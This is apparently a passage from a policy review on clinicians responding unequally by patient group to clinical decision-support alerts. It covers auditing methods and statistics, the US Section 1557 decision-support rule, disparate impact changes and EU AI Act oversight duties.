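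A doctor's surroundings may affect bias more than a training course does. The review describes a study of emergency physicians in which overcrowding and heavy patient loads were associated with higher implicit bias scores after a shift than before it. In a study of 49 American medical schools, bias against sexual minorities fell at 42 and rose at seven. It fell more where students had frequent and positive contact with lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, but students with favourable attitudes may have sought out such contact. Both studies measured attitudes rather than patient care.

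Training that corrects a specific error seems more promising than general bias training. A medical school that corrects false beliefs about pain, or teaches students to recognise rashes on dark skin, can test whether students' decisions improve. The reversed results among doctors who knew the purpose of the thrombolysis study suggest that general bias training could even make doctors overcorrect. Evaluators should therefore compare treatment decisions for matched patients instead of relying only on participants' course ratings or test scores.

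### Asking clinicians to justify their decisions

People may judge more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to explain a decision. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat cite considerable social psychology research supporting this, but there is no direct evidence yet that this expectation reduces selective adherence.

In a hospital, the effect would probably depend on which decisions clinicians had to explain. Many systems require a reason only when a clinician overrides an alert, so overriding takes more time than following the advice and leaves a record. The data-labelling experiment suggests that this extra effort could make clinicians follow a biased model more closely.

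Asking only about overrides would also miss clinicians who accept plausible alerts without opening the chart. A hospital could instead ask clinicians to explain a random sample of decisions, including accepted alerts. A reviewer who didn't know the patient's group could then judge whether the reasons were sound. The main drawback would be the time this takes clinicians and reviewers. The sample would also have to be large enough to include both groups.

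### Regular reports by patient group

A hospital can also send clinicians or departments regular reports of how often they act on each type of alert for different groups. The report should give the number of patients behind each percentage, because most individual clinicians will have too few for a reliable comparison. In the oncology trial, Manz and colleagues excluded six clinicians who had seen fewer than 12 high-risk patients in either the period before the intervention or the period after it. Suppose a clinician sees 12 such patients, six from each of two groups, and has conversations with two chosen at random. About 45% of the time, both will be from the same group, and the report will then show a rate of 33% for that group and zero for the other.

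To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between responding to 80% of flags for one patient group and 70% for another, an auditor needs about 290 flags from each group. A clinician who receives two flags a week for each group will take nearly three years to reach that number. A department of 20 such clinicians will take about seven weeks, but individual biases in opposite directions could cancel out in the department's average.

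One compromise is to adjust each clinician's result toward the department's average, with larger adjustments for clinicians who have fewer data. Suppose the average gap in a department is zero, real gaps between clinicians have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and chance adds a standard deviation of ten. Real differences then account for 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 20%, of the observed variance. If a clinician's report shows a gap of 20 points, the best estimate of the real gap is four points. This adjustment prevents many false accusations, but a clinician with a large bias and few patients will go unnoticed for a long time.

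It is unclear how much such reports would change care. From about a year before the trial until their clinic switched to the intervention, the oncology clinicians received weekly emails comparing their conversation rates with their colleagues'. They still held the conversation in only about 4% of encounters with high-risk patients. The large increase came when the researchers added the patient lists and text messages and rewrote the emails. The emails did not compare groups of patients, but the result suggests that telling clinicians how they are performing may achieve little without a prompt at the right moment.

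Reports also give clinicians an incentive to improve the reported number without improving care. A clinician could close a reported gap by accepting every alert for group B without reading it, or by clicking "accept" and ordering nothing.

### The US rule on decision support

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health care law of 2010, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule about decision support, known as 45 CFR 92.210. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) gives the text in force on July 16, 2026, which has three parts:

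| Paragraph | What a hospital or other covered organisation must do | Which tools it covers |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Not discriminate through the use of the tool | All patient care decision support tools |
| (b) | Make reasonable efforts to identify uses of the tool | Tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability |
| (c) | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use | The tools identified under (b) |

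The definition of a tool includes "any automated or non-automated" method that supports clinical decisions, so a paper flowchart counts as well as a neural network. The duties fall on organisations that receive federal money, including hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices, and not on the software's developer as such. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to these organisations from HHS's civil rights office, explains that other agencies regulate the tools themselves, while the office regulates how health care providers use them.

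Paragraph (a) can therefore apply to case one, where the model is sound and clinicians respond unequally. If a doctor acts on alerts for White patients but dismisses the same alerts for Black patients because of their race, the hospital would struggle to argue that it did not discriminate through the use of the tool. Section 1557 would prohibit this conduct even without the special rule.

Paragraphs (b) and (c) help much less. They apply only if the tool has an input such as race, sex or age, and a fair model might use none of them. The cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so its racial bias would not by itself have triggered these duties. Many models do use age or sex, so the rule covers them. Even then, the hospital only has to make reasonable efforts, and the rule does not require it to compare how clinicians respond to different groups.

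The letter comes closer to doing so. Its suggestions include written policies, staff training, and audits of how tools perform in real use. One example is the pulse oximeter, a finger-clip device that can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. The office suggests that hospitals teach staff about this error, tell them to look for other signs of breathing trouble, and audit how staff use the device. A pulse oximeter does not take race as an input, so the example fits the rule's wording awkwardly, but it shows that the office was thinking about users as well as tools.

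The letter also suggests having staff override potentially discriminatory outputs. This is a sensible protection against a biased model, but the freedom to override also lets clinicians respond unequally to a fair one. A hospital that followed this advice would have more reason to check its overrides by patient group.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists them, and 92.210 is not among them. The letter remains guidance and does not bind hospitals, but it is not among the documents withdrawn in HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026).

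### Whether the hospital has to intend the difference

A more important change concerns what counts as discrimination. Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination (Federal Register, 2026). Federal regulations had also prohibited practices with an unjustified unequal effect, known as disparate impact.

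In July 2026, HHS removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, saying the old provisions had encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race to avoid enforcement. The change took effect immediately, and according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), HHS did not invite public comment first. The announcement does not mention any change to 92.210.

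The change leaves the meaning of Section 1557 open to dispute. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557, like other civil rights laws modelled on Title VI, covers disparate impact. The department could reply that because Section 1557 takes its ban from Title VI, it should have the same limits. Under its regulations, Section 1557 must protect people at least as much as the Title VI regulations do, but that minimum is now lower for race.

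The dispute matters for unequal responses because most of the mechanisms researchers have studied do not involve a deliberate decision to treat anyone worse. The table applies the law to three cases in which the tool is fair.

| What happens | Likely position on race under Section 1557 |
|---|---|
| A doctor knowingly dismisses alerts more readily for Black patients | Prohibited, and the hospital is answerable |
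| A doctor does the same without realising it | Depends on whether the pattern and other evidence establish intent |
| Doctors at a clinic with mostly Black patients ignore alerts for everyone | Prohibited only if the law covers disparate impact |

The second case is the hardest because American law has not settled whether such unwitting bias is intentional. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intent. A hospital's own report of unequal responses could become part of that evidence. This gives the hospital a reason to correct any gap it finds, but it also discourages the hospital from looking for one.

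An intent standard also makes some remedies legally riskier. A hospital that lowered a model's threshold only for Black patients, to make up for doctors dismissing alerts about them, would be intentionally treating patients differently by race. Requiring an assessment for everyone avoids this problem.

The July change to the Title VI regulations concerns race, colour and national origin. Unequal responses by sex, age or disability fall under other laws that Section 1557 also relies on, and the change does not settle how those laws treat unintended effects.

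If the department finds discrimination, it can require the organisation to take remedial action. The rule does not make an employed doctor personally liable. A patient harmed because a doctor dismissed a valid alert might be able to sue for negligence, but the claim would depend on whether the care met professional standards, not on whether another patient received better care.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

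The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include emergency triage software and the AI in many medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations or professionals that use a system, such as hospitals. They must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

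Neither article clearly covers a clinician who uses a fair tool unequally. Under Article 14, oversight should reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination, so a regulator could argue that a hospital must watch for unequal overrides. But the article's specific warning is about trusting a system too much, whereas in case one clinicians trust it too little for some patients. Under the Act, the human overseer is a safeguard against the machine, and neither article requires anyone to check the overseer for bias. The logs could help an auditor if they recorded overrides, but the hospital would have to link those overrides to each patient's group and later treatment.

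These duties also won't apply to most hospital software for some time. The original timetable applies them to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. For stand-alone uses such as emergency triage, it proposed a delay from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 already protects patients more directly against racial discrimination. It covers health care and prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination, so a patient does not have to prove intent. A hospital where clinicians dismissed the same alerts more often for one ethnic group could face a claim under the national laws that implement the directive, whether or not the software counted as high-risk AI. The patient would still need evidence of the pattern, which will usually exist only if the hospital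 has recorded both the alerts and clinicians' responses to them.
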